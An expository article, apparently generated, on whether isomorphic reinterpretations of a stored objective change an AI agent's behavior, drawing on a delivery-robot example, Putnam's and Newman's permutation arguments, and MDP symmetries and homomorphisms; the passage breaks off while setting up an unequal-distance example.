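# Whether isomorphic interpretations of an objective differ in the behavior they produce

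## When are two interpretations of an objective isomorphic?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an objective is the goal a system is meant to pursue, written as a ranking of outcomes from best to worst or as a numerical score on them. An interpretation of the objective assigns a state of the world to each item in the ranking. Two interpretations are isomorphic when the order of the items is the same under both and they differ only in which outcome each item stands for.

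Someone who learns only that a machine ranks *a* over *b* over *c* knows the order of the outcomes but not what they are. The outcome *a* could be a parcel on a doorstep or a parcel in a river. Whether such interpretations lead to different behavior depends on whether there is one machine or two, whether behavior means movements or their effects, and how much of the machine is relabeled along with the outcomes.

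### Rankings, scores and environments

An outcome is a way things can turn out, such as a parcel ending up in a red bin. A preference ranking compares outcomes two at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from two conditions on such a ranking. Completeness requires that of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff is at least as good as Amsterdam. If a ranking of finitely many outcomes meets both conditions, it has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that better outcomes get higher numbers. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order work, so the three cities could get 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 500.

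Preferences among lotteries also reveal how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, a traveler who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam assigns Bangkok utility 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a general result, which Levine (2026) sets out in *Math for AI Safety*. Suppose an agent's preferences among lotteries are complete and transitive, do not reverse abruptly under small changes in probability, and stay the same when both lotteries are mixed with a third in the same proportion. Then the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function *u*, which is unique up to replacement by *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than 0.

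The traveler could therefore write 1, 4 and 5 in place of 0, 3/4 and 1, since 4*u* + 1 turns one list into the other. This rescaling leaves Cardiff ranked first, but an isomorphic reinterpretation, which keeps the original numbers, may rank another city first.

A possible world is a complete way things could be. "The parcel is in the red bin" is true in many possible worlds, which differ in other respects, such as the weather, so one can treat an outcome as the set of worlds in which it occurs.

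The standard model for agents that act step by step is the Markov decision process. *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines it as having five parts. The states are the situations that can arise (a robot at a junction with a parcel on board), and the actions are what the agent can do (drive left, drive right, wait). Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action. For example, driving left might reach the red bin 95 times in 100 and end in a jam the other five. A reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. The discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1, shrinks later rewards; at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. A policy gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

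Objectives in this form are the norm in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the reliance on preferences as the dominant practice and criticizes it, partly because preferences miss the semantic content of the human values behind them. A similar problem arises for any machine, because a list of numbers alone doesn't specify what the numbers are about.

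### Six readings of one ranking

A delivery robot stores three symbols, ranked *a* over *b* over *c*. Each run can end with a parcel in the red bin, a parcel in the blue bin, or no delivery. A reading pairs each symbol with a different outcome. There are three choices for *a*, two left for *b* and one for *c*, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 readings.

| Reading | *a* (best) | *b* (middle) | *c* (worst) |
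|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red bin | blue bin | no delivery |
| 2 | blue bin | red bin | no delivery |
| 3 | red bin | no delivery | blue bin |
| 4 | blue bin | no delivery | red bin |
| 5 | no delivery | red bin | blue bin |
| 6 | no delivery | blue bin | red bin |

All six readings share one structure. Let *f*(*x*) be the outcome that a reading *f* gives to the symbol *x*. The reading ranks *f*(*x*) above *f*(*y*) exactly when the robot stores *x* above *y*. For any second reading *g*, replacing each *f*(*x*) with *g*(*x*) is a permutation, a one-to-one rearrangement of the three outcomes, and it turns the first ranking into the second. Between reading 1 and reading 4, for instance, it replaces the red bin with the blue bin, the blue bin with no delivery, and no delivery with the red bin. "Red above blue" in reading 1 becomes "blue above no delivery", which holds in reading 4, and the other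 comparisons are preserved in the same way. If the robot also stores utilities, say 1, 3/4 and 0, then *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) both get the utility stored for *x*.

Many objectives are not isomorphic to this one. If a robot stores a ranking with *a* first and *b* and *c* tied below it, no reshuffling of outcomes will remove the tie. Its six readings also yield only three distinct rankings, because swapping the tied outcomes leaves the ranking unchanged. A robot with utilities 1, 1/10 and 0 has the same order as one with 1, 3/4 and 0, but different strengths of preference. The first robot would choose a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes over the middle outcome for certain, and the second would not.

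Readings 5 and 6 look perverse because we know that nobody builds a delivery robot in order to have no deliveries, but the ranking doesn't contain that information. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about the words of a whole language in his permutation argument.

Logicians also call worlds isomorphic, in a narrower sense. *Quantified preference logic* (2012) calls two possible worlds isomorphic when some permutation of the objects in them makes every predicate of a fixed vocabulary match from one world to the other. Exchanging two identical parcels gives a world isomorphic to the original. A world with the parcel in the red bin is not isomorphic to one with the parcel in the blue bin if the vocabulary includes the word "red", but it is if the vocabulary has no color words and the bins are otherwise alike. The paper raises the possibility that rational agents cannot tell isomorphic worlds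 apart, and defines a class of utilities that value such worlds equally. Isomorphism among the six readings of the robot's ranking requires much less, since the outcomes that trade places need not resemble each other.

### One machine described twice, or two machines built

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each line carries either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for True, the gate computes conjunction, because its output is True only when both inputs are. If low voltage stands for True, the same gate computes inclusive disjunction, because its output is True when at least one input is. Fresco and colleagues conclude that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes, but swapping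 the labels does not change any of the gate's voltages.

Reinterpreting a finished robot's objective likewise doesn't change what the robot does. If one engineer reads *a* as the red bin and another reads it as the blue bin, the robot moves the same way whichever reading is right. The engineers may still disagree about something real, such as whether today's run was a success, but they couldn't settle it by watching a film of the run.

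In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) model an agent and its environment as two coupled machines, and add a "good set" of states in which the agent should keep the combined system. For a thermostat, the good set might contain every state in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. The dynamics of the two machines are physical and can be tested, but the good set comes from an observer, and a different observer might ascribe other goals and beliefs to the same system. Virgo and colleagues still think the system limits how it can be interpreted, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

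An interpretation can affect behavior when it guides how a machine is built. Suppose six teams each build a robot to carry out a different one of the six readings, and every robot has an accurate map and working wheels. On a day when both bins have room, robots 1 and 3 drive to the red bin, robots 2 and 4 drive to the blue bin, and robots 5 and 6 stay where they are. Anyone on the warehouse floor can see these differences.

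Evidence about one of these cases does not carry over to the other. Relabeling a gate changes no voltage, but that is no reason to expect the six robots to act alike. And the fact that the six robots act differently does not prove that a seventh, found in a warehouse without its documentation, has a single correct description.

### What counts as behavior

Robots 1 and 3 both rank the red bin first. If the red bin has room every day for a year, their logs for that year are identical. When the bin later fills up, robot 1 takes its parcel to the blue bin, but robot 3 keeps its parcel because it ranks making no delivery above using the blue bin. The two robots differed all along in their behavioral dispositions, meaning what a system would do under every possible course of evidence, including courses that never occur. *Why Broad Content Can’t Influence Behaviour* (Gaukroger, 2016) illustrates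 such unexercised powers with a toaster, which has the power to toast bread even if nobody has ever plugged it in.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) represent a system's dispositions mathematically as a transducer. A transducer consists of a probability distribution over the system's next output and, for each possible output and each input that may follow it, another transducer that covers everything afterwards. It does not refer to internal states. Robots 1 and 3 are different transducers even during the year when their logs match. McGregor and colleagues also prove that every deterministic transducer is the only optimal policy for some pairing of an environment with a goal. In general there are many such pairings, so even complete knowledge of a system's dispositions does not identify a single goal.

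How much that matters depends on what a preference is. In revealed preference theory, which is popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose, so two agents with the same dispositions have the same preferences by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgments that explain choices. On that view, two agents could make the same choices but have different preferences.

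The same movements can also have different effects in different surroundings. Narrow behavior is a system's outputs given its inputs, described without mentioning anything beyond its sensors and motors. Wide behavior is what those outputs bring about in the system's actual surroundings. Levine gives the example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat sends its usual signal, and the room gets even colder.

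The usual philosophical example is Putnam's Twin Earth, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes is XYZ instead of H₂O. Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth raise their glasses with the same movement, but Oscar drinks water and his duplicate drinks XYZ. Christopher Peacocke counts this as different behavior. Gaukroger replies that if someone switched the two men without their knowledge, each would drink what the other had been drinking, so the difference comes from their surroundings and not from the men. On this view, a fair comparison puts both men in the same context. Gaukroger also grants that people classify behavior for different purposes and that several classifications can coexist. A mechanic testing motors needs a narrow description, which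 leaves out the surroundings, while a manager looking for a missing parcel needs a wide one, which includes them.

Dispositions, too, can be described narrowly or widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* recounts Tyler Burge's thought experiment about a man with mistaken beliefs about arthritis. The man and his counterpart in another linguistic community have all the same dispositions when these are described without assuming that anything exists outside the man, but Burge holds that their beliefs are about different ailments.

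### Relabeling the outcomes alone, or everything together

A ranking produces behavior only in combination with beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes. Levine points out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and that a pizza drone whose map marks a highway as the destination will set the pizza down in traffic. It therefore matters whether a reinterpretation changes only the ranking or also the beliefs.

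The red bin is at the end of the left lane, and the blue bin is at the end of the right lane. We start with reading 1 unchanged, then swap red and blue in more and more parts of the setup.

| Where red and blue change places | Top-ranked outcome | Where the left lane leads, on the robot's map | Robot drives | Parcel ends up in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nowhere | red bin | red bin | left | red bin |
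| the ranking | blue bin | red bin | right | blue bin |
| the ranking and the map | blue bin | blue bin | left | red bin |
| the ranking, the map and the warehouse | blue bin | blue bin | left | blue bin |

Swapping red and blue in the robot's ranking alone changes where it goes. Swapping them in its map as well restores the original movements, provided the sensor readings are also swapped, so that the signal for a full red bin now counts as the signal for a full blue one. If workers also swap the bins themselves, the robot moves the same way but the parcel lands in the blue bin. Whether isomorphic interpretations differ in behavior therefore depends on which of these are swapped, and on whether "behavior" means the robot's movements or where the parcel lands.

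Exchanging both the ranking and the map leaves the robot with a wrong map. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a formal test that a description with a wrong map can still pass. Their interpretation map takes each internal state of a machine to a probability distribution over the hidden states of an external world. The beliefs it ascribes must change with each new input as Bayes' theorem requires, and the machine's actions must be optimal given those beliefs and a goal. One can check these consistency requirements by inspecting the machine without looking at its environment, so a machine can meet them with a false model of the world. Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with the original literature on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as ways to reduce surprise. That literature derives the model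 from the actual environment, which would rule out the robot with the wrong map. One cannot choose between the two approaches from behavior alone because, as Levine notes, the same behavior fits many pairings of a goal with a model.

Converting the agent and its world together, as when the workers swap the bins, also has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen consider agents built for environments whose rewards can be any whole number, and a second set of environments whose rewards are only even numbers. A wrapper that halves each reward before it reaches the agent lets the old agents run in the new environments. If the environments are converted to match, whichever of two agents does better before the conversion also does better after it. Relabeling states and actions together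 can also map an environment onto itself. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) calls such a relabeling an automorphism, and a warehouse whose left half exactly mirrors its right half has one.

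## Why might a ranking leave open what it ranks?

The delivery robot's ranking has six readings because the order of its symbols does not determine which outcome each symbol stands for. Philosophers found the same ambiguity in two much larger structures, the laws of physics and the sentences of a whole language.

### Newman's objection to Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know the unperceived world only by inference from our perceptions, and that we can infer its structure but not its qualities. Someone who hears notes of different pitches can infer that the stimuli differ and that they form a series matching the pitches, but not what the stimuli are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman compared knowledge of structure alone to what a blind man could be told about a picture, and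 objected that such knowledge is hardly knowledge at all.

Newman defines two systems as having the same structure when we can pair off their members so that two members of one system are related exactly when their partners in the other are. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

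Now suppose that all we know about some collection of things is that some relation among them has the structure of that drawing. If the drawing has four dots, we can take any four things, such as a spoon, a river, the Moon and the number seven, assign one to each dot, and list the pairs that a line joins. Russell's own definition of a relation counts this list as one, and the list has the required structure. Only the number of things mattered. Newman concluded that if we know only the structure of the world, we know only what follows from its existence and perhaps how many things it contains.

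A defender of Russell could reply that a bare list of pairs is not a real relation. Newman answered with four things named *a*, α, β and γ, and a relation that links *a* to each of the others and links no other pair. "Has a name from a different alphabet" fits this pattern and is more than a list. It is a trivial relation, but to exclude it, the defender has to say which relations are important, when all we know about the candidates is the pattern they share. Newman thought Russell would have to admit some knowledge that goes beyond structure, such as a direct understanding of what it is for two events to be close in space and time.

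The robot's case is a small example of this. Someone who knows only that the robot strictly ranks three outcomes knows how many outcomes there are and that none are tied, but not what they are, because any three things can be put in order.

### Putnam's permutation argument

Newman asked which relation holds among a given set of things, while Hilary Putnam asked which things our words refer to. Putnam argued against metaphysical realism, the view that the world consists of a fixed totality of mind-independent objects and that true sentences correspond to it. In *Models and Reality* (1980), he imagined an interpretation of English on which "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" to cats, with every other predicate adjusted so that everything we believe stays true.

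A world with two objects is enough to see how this works. Tom is a cat and is awake. Rex is a dog and is asleep. The language has their two names and the predicates "is a cat" and "is asleep". We exchange Tom and Rex everywhere:

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | names Tom | names Rex |
| "Rex" | names Rex | names Tom |
| "is a cat" | applies to Tom only | applies to Rex only |
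| "is asleep" | applies to Rex only | applies to Tom only |

"Tom is a cat" is true on the usual interpretation because "cat" applies to what "Tom" refers to. On the permuted interpretation, "Tom" refers to Rex and "cat" applies to Rex, so the sentence is still true. "Tom is asleep" is false on both interpretations. "Some cat is asleep" is also false on both, since neither has an object to which both predicates apply. The predicates have to change along with the names, because "Tom is a cat" would become false if we exchanged only the names.

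The same recipe works for any number of objects. Let π be a permutation of them. A name that referred to *x* now refers to π(*x*), and a predicate that applied to *x* now applies to π(*x*). If "chases" held between *x* and *y*, it now holds between π(*x*) and π(*y*). Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. So do sentences with "not", "and" and "or", because their truth depends only on that of their parts, and sentences with "some" and "every", because these words still range over the same objects. Button points out in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments* that no further sentence of the language could distinguish the two interpretations. The proof also needs so little set theory that a realist who accepts ordinary mathematics has to accept it.

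The new objects can even be of a different kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* starts with a theory of three sentences: Bolt is Jamaican, Powell is Jamaican, and Gatlin is not. If "Bolt" stands for 3, "Powell" for 5 and "Gatlin" for 4, and "is Jamaican" applies to odd numbers, all three sentences are still true.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam argued that a deviant interpretation can also go undetected when we ask what would be true in other circumstances. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) summarizes his example, which reinterprets "A cat is on a mat". If a world contains both a cat on a mat and a cherry on a tree, "cat" refers there to cherries and "mat" to trees. If it has a cat on a mat but no cherries on trees, the words keep their usual reference. In all remaining worlds they refer to quarks, and the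 sentence is false. The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same possible worlds as the original, although in many of them it is about cherries.

Putnam thought it absurd that "cat" might really refer to cherries, and he blamed metaphysical realism for the absurdity. In his view, people who use a language have already interpreted it, and they can dismiss the exchange of cats and dogs because they do not intend "cat" to refer to dogs. Some realists hoped that causal links would tie words to things, but Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", which one can permute like the rest.

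Sher, in *The model-theoretic argument*, agrees that a pattern of true and false sentences cannot fix what words refer to, but denies that a theory of reference is limited to such a pattern, because its sentences already have meanings. Theorists can borrow the word "cause" from other theories, use it to work out what other words refer to, and later revise the borrowed meaning. This is a reasonable description of how people study their own language, since nobody starts with uninterpreted symbols. Sher's point also helps an engineer who labels the robot's top outcome "red bin", because that label already has a meaning in English, which the bare symbol *a* lacks.

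### The same construction for objectives

Psychologists often model the brain as a computer that represents the world in an inner language. But the program for using that language refers only to what is inside the computer, so Putnam asked how the language's predicates could come to apply to anything outside. The same question arises for a stored objective, and the mathematics is simpler because there are no sentences to check.

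Let *u* and *v* be utility functions on the same finite set of outcomes, and suppose that they use the same values equally often. Then there is a permutation ρ of the outcomes such that *u*(*x*) = *v*(ρ(*x*)) for every outcome *x*. Here is an example with four places where a parcel could end up:

| Outcome | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| red bin | 5 | 2 |
| blue bin | 5 | 0 |
| front desk | 2 | 5 |
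| no delivery | 0 | 5 |

To construct ρ, we match each outcome's value under *u* with an equal value under *v*. The red and blue bins have value 5 under *u*, and the front desk and no delivery have value 5 under *v*, so there are two ways to pair them. The front desk then pairs with the red bin at value 2, and no delivery pairs with the blue bin at value 0. Every outcome has exactly one value under each function, so these pairs make up a permutation. The method fails for a function with values 5, 2, 2 and 0, which has only one outcome to pair with the two that *u* scores at 5.

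If only the order matters, we can ignore the numbers and describe a ranking by the sizes of its tied groups, from best to worst. Three outcomes have 13 possible rankings but only four shapes: six rankings have no ties, three have a tie at the top, three have a tie at the bottom, and one has all three outcomes tied. A ranking's structure therefore fixes only the number of outcomes and the pattern of ties. Similarly, Sher observes that in language, permutations change the reference of "cat" but not of formal terms such as "is identical to", "is non-empty" or "has exactly three members". For a strict ranking, "exactly one outcome is best" remains true under every permutation, while "the red bin is best" does not.

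Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, uses such permutations to work out how an agent should choose when it is unsure which of two utility functions is right. The agent can't simply average the functions, because the scale of each is arbitrary. But if they take the same values after rescaling, as in Armstrong's example of five strategies with utilities −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5, the agent can treat them as one function and be unsure only about which strategy has which label. That is ordinary uncertainty about consequences, so the agent should weight each rescaled function by its probability and choose the strategy with the highest total.

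Suppose reading 1 (red bin, then blue bin, then no delivery) and reading 4 (blue bin, then no delivery, then red bin) are equally likely, with utilities of 1, 3/4 and 0 for the first, second and third options in each. The red bin's expected utility is 0.5, the blue bin's is 0.875, and no delivery's is 0.375. The robot should use the blue bin, even though reading 1 ranks it second.

A commenter, owencb, suspected that Armstrong's conclusion didn't follow from the stated assumptions, perhaps because it relied on a hidden choice of how to match the labels. Armstrong replied that any other matching gives the same recommendation. However, treating the two functions as one also assumes that a score of 1 is worth as much under reading 1 as under reading 4, which doesn't follow from the two readings having the same shape.

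### Ambiguity without symmetry

This ambiguity need not come from a symmetry in the ranking, though some structures do have symmetries. In one of Newman's examples, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and no one knows anyone else. If everyone moves one place around the circle, the pattern of acquaintance stays the same, so you can't tell A from B by the pattern alone.

A finite strict ranking has no such symmetry. Any rearrangement that preserves the ranking must leave the best outcome in place, because only that outcome has nothing above it. It must also leave the second-best in place, because only that outcome has exactly one above it, and so on to the bottom. (Infinite rankings can be different. If outcomes are ranked like the integers, moving every outcome up one place preserves the order.) Each place in the robot's ranking therefore has a unique description: best, middle or worst.

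A strict ranking can still have more than one reading, because "best" describes a place in the ranking and not the outcome that fills it. Putting the blue bin at the top instead of the red bin gives a different ranking with the same structure, which is all that isomorphism requires.

Symmetry reduces the number of different rankings that the readings produce. There are *n*! ways to match *n* outcomes to *n* places, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. If there are no ties, each matching gives a different ranking, so ten outcomes have 3,628,800 rankings. A tie among *k* outcomes divides the number by *k*!, since exchanging tied outcomes doesn't change the ranking. The function *u* in the table has one tie between two outcomes, so its 24 matchings give 12 different assignments of utilities. If all the outcomes are tied, every matching gives the same ranking.

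### Where rankings and theories differ

A ranking is easier to reinterpret than a scientific theory because it has less structure. Anyone who swaps the meanings of "cat" and "dog" in English must also reinterpret "barks", "purrs" and the name of every pet, and many of the reinterpreted predicates will be strange. Realists can object to that strangeness, as David Lewis did when he argued that some things are more eligible than others to be a word's referent. A bare ranking contains only the relation "at least as good as", so nothing else needs to be reinterpreted, and the blue bin is as ordinary a thing to care about as the red one.

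Putnam's example with cherries also changes less than a permutation of outcomes does. Suppose a machine ranks all worlds in which "A cat is on a mat" is true above all others. Under Putnam's reinterpretation, the sentence is true in the same worlds, so the same worlds stay at the top. Exchanging the red bin and the blue bin in the robot's ranking puts different worlds at the top, so the same delivery may count as a success on one reading and a disappointment on the other.

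Adding information to the robot's memory helps only if some of it already has a meaning. Suppose the robot also stores a record that *a* is at the end of the left lane. If "left lane" already refers to a particular lane, the record rules out the readings on which *a* is something else. But if "left lane" is also uninterpreted, we can reinterpret it together with *a* and keep the record true.

### Preferences and the content of values

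Some critics of current AI alignment research also argue, on different grounds, that preferences or objective functions lack the content of human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept. Mathematically, it is just an ordering of two options. Whether it is taken as a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgment, it conveys only that one option is better. Utility functions are thin for the same reason. Human values such as helpfulness, honesty and health are "thick", because they describe things as well as evaluating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system without a model of the reasons behind someone's preferences is unlikely to extend them to new options in a way that the person would endorse.

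This argument is about how people form preferences and does not rely on permutations. It also applies when we know which option is which. For example, we may know that a warehouse manager prefers the red bin to the blue bin, but not whether that is because the red bin is closer to the exit or because it is drier. We then can't predict where the manager would rank a new green bin.

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that robust alignment requires communication in language. The objective functions that programmers write as stand-ins for what people want are too rigid to keep up with changing values. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behavior, so programmers don't have to write it by hand. But many reward functions fit any observed behavior, which LaCroix likens to Ludwig Wittgenstein's rule-following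 problem, in which any finite series of examples fits many rules. LaCroix asks which reward function lies behind a person's behavior, whereas Putnam's permutation argument applies even to someone who has the function's complete list of values but doesn't know which outcomes they belong to.

One of LaCroix's examples comes close to the problem of isomorphic readings. A person picks a number and a machine has to guess it. Both receive a payoff only if the guess is right, so their interests coincide perfectly, yet the machine may well fail. Its objective puts one number at the top and ties all the others below, but that structure doesn't identify the top number. Pointing at the number would be enough, so the example supports a need for information more than a need for language. LaCroix accepts that simple signals can align simple values but argues that complex values require language.

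## Does acting in a world settle which interpretation is right?

A ranking written on paper has no more connection to the red bin than to the blue one, but a working robot's camera responds to colored light and its wheels carry it down particular lanes. Embedding an agent means placing it in a world where what its sensors respond to and what its actions cause are fixed. According to the embedding reply to the permutation argument, most interpretations of an embedded machine's ranking imply that it would keep acting against its own goal, so its behavior rules those interpretations out.

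### Testing an undocumented robot

Suppose someone finds a delivery robot without its documentation, and its memory contains only *a* over *b* over *c*. Both bins have room and are equally far away. The robot drives to the red bin and drops off its parcel. If it ranks the blue bin first, it should have gone there, and if it ranks no delivery first, it should have stayed where it was. Only readings 1 and 3, which rank the red bin first, fit what it did. To decide between those two, the finder can fill the red bin and see whether the robot uses the blue one.

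The method also works for longer rankings. If a robot strictly ranks ten bins, the finder can offer all ten, remove the one the robot chooses, offer the other nine, and so on. The first choice eliminates nine-tenths of the readings, and nine choices leave only one.

The robot could rank the blue bin first and still drive left if its map wrongly put the blue bin at the end of the left lane. But its camera should show the error on the first trip, and if the robot corrects its map from what it sees, it will drive right the next day. If it keeps driving left for a year, anyone who still thinks it ranks the blue bin first has to add that it never learns from its camera, even though the same camera guides it around the shelves. They also can't treat the signal for red light as a report of blue light, because embedding fixes what the signal responds to.

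This reply assumes that we can tell where the machine ends and the world begins. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in describing agents that are part of their own environment, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kind of parts as her surroundings, which may contain copies of her, so she has no well-defined channels for input and output. A robot with one camera and four wheels resembles Alexei. But for a program that runs in many copies and can rewrite its own image-processing software, we would first have to decide what counts as a sensor, and different decisions could favor different interpretations.

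### Environments with mirror images

How the behavior of two robots with permuted objectives compares depends on the environment. Let σ be a permutation of the states of a Markov decision process. For each state *s*, let α*ₛ* match the actions available in *s* one-to-one with the actions available in σ(*s*). Together these maps are an automorphism of the environment if

P(σ(*t*) | σ(*s*), α*ₛ*(*a*)) = P(*t* | *s*, *a*)

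for all states *s* and *t* and every action *a* available in *s*. Here P(*t* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *t*.

For example, suppose a warehouse has a lane to the red bin on the left and an identical lane to the blue bin on the right. The permutation σ swaps every place on the left with its mirror image on the right and leaves the junction between the lanes in place. Each state needs its own action map because the map at the junction swaps "drive left" and "drive right", while the map within a lane matches "drive on" in one lane with "drive on" in the other.

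*On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) also requires an automorphism to preserve rewards. The definition above omits this requirement because a reinterpretation changes the rewards. The definition therefore applies to a Markov decision process without its reward function, which *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms* (Wolfe and Barto) calls a controlled Markov process.

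Let R be a reward function. The permuted reward R^σ assigns to the pair (σ(*s*), α*ₛ*(*a*)) the number that R assigns to (*s*, *a*). When rewards depend only on states, permuting a reward function just swaps which states get which rewards, as *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) describes.

If σ and its action maps form an automorphism, the best policy for R^σ is the mirror image of the best policy for R. To see why, consider the highest expected total that an agent can earn in a limited number of steps. With no steps left, this total is 0 in every state under both rewards. Suppose that with *k* steps left, the best total from σ(*t*) under R^σ equals the best total from *t* under R, which we can write as V*ₖ*(*t*). With one more step, taking action *a* in state *s* under R is worth

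R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ*ₜ* P(*t* | *s*, *a*) V*ₖ*(*t*),

where γ is the discount factor and the sum runs over all states *t*. Taking α*ₛ*(*a*) in σ(*s*) under R^σ is worth exactly as much. The immediate reward is the same by the definition of R^σ, the probabilities are the same because the maps form an automorphism, and we have assumed that the later totals are the same. The equality therefore holds for any number of steps. It also holds without a limit, because discounting makes very late rewards negligible. So an action is best in *s* under R exactly when its partner is best in σ(*s*) under R^σ.

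In the mirrored warehouse, a robot that ranks the red bin first drives left, and one that ranks the blue bin first drives right. The robots differ only in direction. Their trips take equally long and succeed equally often, and the two robots score equally well, each by its own standard.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves a related result about changing the environment instead of the reward. The conversion makes a second policy produce the same transitions in the new environment as a first policy did in the original. If the reward depends only on those transitions and the first policy was optimal, the second is optimal in the converted environment and performs equally well. A warehouse that matches its own mirror image needs no conversion.

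The proof fails if the left lane is one step long and the right lane is five. From the junction, one action reaches the red bin in one step, but no action reaches the blue bin in one step. Swapping the bins therefore changes the transition probabilities, so the best policy for the permuted reward need not mirror the best policy for the original reward.

Physical differences between objects can also break a symmetry. In one of Wolfe and Barto's examples, an agent has to move a chosen block to a given position, and blue blocks are more slippery than others. The goal is the same for blue and green blocks, but the method and the chance of success differ. In a test with three blocks, Wolfe and Barto's algorithm correctly sorted the blocks into two types, blue and not blue. In another test, blue and green blocks stuck to blocks of their own color and all other combinations behaved normally. The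 algorithm put blue and green in one type and red and yellow in another. If blue and green blocks are equally sticky, exchanging the two colors everywhere in that world preserves its dynamics, so an agent told to move the green block can copy the plan for the blue one. Exchanging blue and red changes the dynamics, so a red block may need a different plan.

### Homomorphisms

These symmetries are a special case of the Markov decision process homomorphism. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) credits the idea to Balaraman Ravindran and Andrew Barto, who proposed it in 2001. In *SMDP Homomorphisms*, they extended it to semi-Markov processes, in which actions can take different lengths of time.

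A homomorphism maps one decision process onto another, which is often smaller, while preserving what matters for choosing actions. It consists of a map *f* from the old states to the new ones and, for each old state *s*, a map *gₛ* from its actions to those of *f*(*s*). Several old states or actions may share an image. The maps must meet two conditions:

- The reward for *gₛ*(*a*) in *f*(*s*) equals the reward for *a* in *s*.
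- The probability that *gₛ*(*a*) leads from *f*(*s*) to a new state equals the total probability that *a* leads from *s* to any of the old states that *f* merges into it.

If the maps are all one-to-one, the two processes differ only in their labels. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran call such a homomorphism an isomorphism, and an isomorphism from a process to itself an automorphism.

Engineers use homomorphisms to avoid solving the same problem twice. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) gives the example of CartPole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The correct response to a pole leaning left is the mirror image of the correct response to one leaning right, so an agent that knows one can work out the other. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to environments built on graphs, where two states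 may represent the same configuration up to a symmetry of the graph.

Suppose a robot in the mirrored warehouse values both bins equally. We can fold the warehouse down the middle to get a smaller problem with one lane and one bin, where the best policy is to drive down the lane. To apply this policy to the full warehouse, Ravindran and Barto divide the probability of each action in the small problem equally among the original actions that map to it, so the robot goes left half the time and right half the time. Ravindran and Barto proved that converting an optimal policy for the small problem this way always gives an optimal policy for the original.

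A robot that ranks the red bin above the blue bin can't use this shortcut, because the bins have different rewards and the first condition forbids merging them. The warehouse is still symmetric, but the robot's objective isn't, so swapping the bins gives a different objective and mirror-image behavior. The swap would leave the objective unchanged if it had the same symmetry as the warehouse.

Checking whether a proposed rearrangement is an automorphism is easy, since one only has to compare probabilities. Finding the symmetries is harder. Narayanamurthy and Ravindran proved that this problem is equivalent, up to polynomial extra work, to deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the labels on their points. One difficulty is that a single rearrangement of the states may have a huge number of possible action maps. So in a large environment, it may not be obvious whether two readings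 would produce mirror-image behavior.

### When the difference shows

Now suppose the red bin is one step from the robot and the blue bin is five steps away in the other direction. Each run ends at the first delivery. The robot's favorite bin has utility 1, the other bin has utility 0.7, and no delivery has utility 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delivery *n* steps away is worth its utility times 0.9ⁿ.

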